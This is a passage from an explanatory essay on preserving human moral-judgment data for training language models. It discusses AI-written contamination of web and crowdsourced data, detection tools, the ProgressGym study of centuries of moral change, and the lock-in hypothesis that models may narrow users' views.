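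The share of AI text was 11.6 percent on the sites with the most important incoming links, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and 27.5 percent on the least connected, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Government and educational sites had less AI text than commercial ones. A developer could therefore reduce contamination by keeping only prominent and institutional sites, but would lose many of the places where ordinary people describe their lives. Visokay and colleagues didn't examine moral text separately, so the share of AI text there could be higher or lower.

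The 24 percent figure may overstate the share of human opinion that has disappeared, because it includes pages whose human authors used a model only to edit their own argument. Visokay and colleagues also mention research by the company Graphite, in which the AI share of newly published English-language articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. But the total amount of AI text on the web can keep rising even if its share of new articles has levelled off.

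Researchers can estimate how much AI text a collection contains more reliably than they can identify which pages are AI-written. Visokay and colleagues calibrated two detectors partly on web pages from before 2022. Almost any page flagged in that set is a false alarm, so the flag rate helps researchers correct later estimates. This correction works for large groups of pages, but developers can't use it to decide which pages to delete. Detectors are also much weaker outside English. One of the two caught only about 15 percent of the AI text in a multilingual test, so the researchers didn't use it on non-English pages.

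Paying people for new judgments doesn't solve the problem, because some workers use models too. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers to write text, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed them, which suggests that others missed some. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that about a third of workers use models for writing tasks.

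The researchers who noticed AI answers identified them mostly by writing style and suspiciously fast completion. Most excluded the answers they suspected, but about one in seven kept them without special treatment. Common precautions were warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, which can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate authentic answers from model-assisted ones in this setting. In their own survey, nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in some answers.

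The survey covered written answers. Workers have less to gain from asking a model which of two buttons to press, so plain verdicts may be more trustworthy than written reasons. But even light help from a model can matter for moral text. Velutharambath and colleagues cite studies in which model assistance made different authors' writing more alike, changed a text's meaning, or suppressed less common perspectives.

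The effect on a training loop is easy to illustrate. Take the earlier example in which people excuse the son 20 percent of the time and each model writes "permissible" half as often as it appears in its training data. With 10 percent human data in every round, the share in the training data settled at 3.6 percent. Now suppose the developer collects that 10 percent afresh each round, and a third of the workers paste in the latest model's verdict. If r is the share in the training data, it settles where

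r = 0.1 × (2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × r/2) + 0.9 × r/2

which gives 2.5 percent. With 50 percent supposedly human data, the share settles at 10 percent instead of 13.3. Contamination on this scale wouldn't make human data useless, but the developer would be getting less protection than the nominal share implies. The loss would also be hard to notice, because every item would carry a human worker's name.

Accumulation has a similar weakness in practice. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping real data alongside synthetic data assumes a developer can tell them apart. The paper proposes screening a whole collection before training on it. Its program measures how varied the collection's vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases drop off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then calculates how much this profile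 differs from that of a reference collection of clean text.

In small tests on English text, the program ranked collections by contamination even when the text came from types of model that the researchers had left out during development. A simple method of setting the alarm threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but a more careful method came close to the target. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code needed separate calibration because human writing in those fields is naturally repetitive. Prayers, oaths and religious rulings might need it too, or a filter could mistake traditional moral writing for machine output. In the fine-tuning test, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so it remains unclear whether removing suspicious text improves a model.

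Both detection methods depend on text from before generative AI. Visokay and colleagues use old web pages to estimate false alarms, and Myakala and colleagues use old text to define clean writing. An old human record is therefore useful for checking new data even if a developer doesn't train on it. *Scruples* dates from 2020, so it can serve this purpose. The judgments in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* date from late 2024, so a chatbot could have written some of the reasons presented as human.

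Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss a chatbot's influence on what people write themselves. After a year of taking moral advice from a chatbot, a person might write every word of an answer unaided and still repeat the chatbot's view.

### Old records and changing morals

Text that predates chatbots avoids this problem, but it ties the model to what people thought when it was written. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tools for studying how moral views change over centuries. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. They fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of nine centuries.

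The texts show large shifts, such as religious content peaking in the 16th century, around the time of the Reformation, and falling sharply after the 17th. A model tied to the record of 1550 would have treated that emphasis on religion as permanent. The texts are weaker evidence of what most people believed, because the collection is almost entirely in English and consists largely of what people printed and preserved. Qiu and colleagues also concede that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from a great deal of modern text.

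Replay guarantees every stored view a minimum share of the training data, so it also preserves old errors. If 90 percent of the verdicts from some past century defended slavery, and replaying them made up 10 percent of each round's training data, at least 9 percent of that data would defend slavery. We can recognise that mistake because most people have since changed their minds. A record from 2020 probably contains mistakes too, but we don't know which verdicts are wrong.

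Qiu and colleagues propose that models should follow moral change instead of keeping the values of one period. One of their tests has a model keep up with preferences as they change over the centuries, and another has it predict later preferences. One approach retrains the model on each new set of preferences as it arrives, while another extends past trends and trains the model on the forecast. If 10, 15 and 20 percent of people accepted a practice in three successive periods, a straight-line forecast would give 25 percent for the next.

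Neither approach won consistently, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but their prediction test gives a higher score for being close to later centuries, so any lasting change would count as progress, even a change for the worse. The test can measure whether a model predicts moral change, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

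### The lock-in hypothesis

A third test in ProgressGym lets the model's outputs influence the simulated people who train it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider this situation in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident. Over time, alternative views would become marginal or disappear. The model of co-evolving preferences discussed earlier has a similar loop, but this one concerns how much people trust what they hear.

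In the mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI system all try to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief partly consists of their own. One trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of that recycled evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

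If the product is below 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows faster than new observations can correct it, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, so a large population doesn't automatically have this effect. The proof also concerns questions with a correct answer. For moral disputes without one, it supports only the weaker conclusion that people could grow more certain without hearing any new reasons.

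The researchers then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion from a Reddit debate forum and consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read everyone's opinions. On one of the four topics, whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring from the Supreme Court, opinions began in two camps, but after 200 rounds almost everyone held nearly the same view. On each topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn than people simulated by one small model.

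Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 real users and OpenAI's models on a public website. They measured how much the concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages differed from one another. This variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

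The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because other things may have changed around the same dates, as the researchers acknowledge. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The topics people bring to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their convictions. Someone who starts using GPT-4 mainly for work might mention fewer moral subjects without changing their beliefs. The study gives a reason to worry about lock-in, but we don't yet know whether it is happening.

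### What an old record does to people who have moved on

If models influence their users, stored human data are valuable because no model influenced the people who wrote them. But that influence also means that replaying the data in training can pull the public's moral views back towards the past.

Suppose the stored verdicts excuse the son 20 percent of the time, and the public has since come to excuse him 60 percent of the time through its own experience and argument. A model trained with 10 percent stored verdicts and 90 percent current opinion would excuse him 56 percent of the time. If users then move halfway towards the model's view, the public figure falls to 58 percent. Each round shrinks the gap between the public and the old record by 5 percent, so after 14 rounds the public would excuse the son only about 40 percent of the time, even though nobody had offered a new argument against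 him. The calculation exaggerates the effect by assuming that people have no other influences, but it shows that an old record can shift public opinion when people listen to the model.

Freedom from model influence doesn't make a moral view better. People in earlier centuries learned their morals from churches, governments and neighbours, and plenty of that influence was bad. A person who changes their mind because a chatbot raised a good objection has arguably improved their view. Developers need to distinguish persuasion by reasons from repetition of a model's existing bias, and they can't do that from a text's date or authorship.

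### Dating, weighting and adding to the record

Dating every stored text would let a model learn "most people said this in 2020" instead of "this is wrong". A developer could put the date and source at the start of each text, then test whether the model can describe how opinion has changed. Nobody in the studies described here has tested this as a form of replay. Dating would work best for questions about what people think. When a user asks what to do, the model still has to answer, and the dates don't determine how much each period should count.

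Giving newer items more weight reduces the influence of outdated views, but it also favors text that a chatbot may have written over text that certainly predates chatbots. The right balance probably differs by subject. Views on whether a son may deceive his dying father might change slowly enough for a record from 2020 to remain useful for years. But the older record contains almost nothing on whether it is disrespectful to have a chatbot write a condolence letter.

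Adding new judgments while keeping the old ones seems the most promising option, if the developer controls how people give them. The developer could put the same cases to a new representative sample every year, under supervision and before anyone consults a model. Repeating the cases would help distinguish a change in views from a change in the questions. If people who rarely use chatbots changed their views as much as heavy users did, direct influence from the models would be an unlikely explanation. Qiu and colleagues, in their work on lock-in, suggest that researchers outside AI companies could run a stronger test with a browser extension that randomly alters what a chatbot tells different users.

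Such a survey need not be huge. Thirty verdicts on each of 500 cases would total 15,000 verdicts a year, a small fraction of the number in *Scruples*. For a case that splits 80 to 20, thirty verdicts would typically put the minority share about seven points too high or too low. But if different people judged each case, the average minority share across all 500 would usually be accurate to within one point. That is precise enough to detect a gradual loss of disagreement, both among people and in the model.
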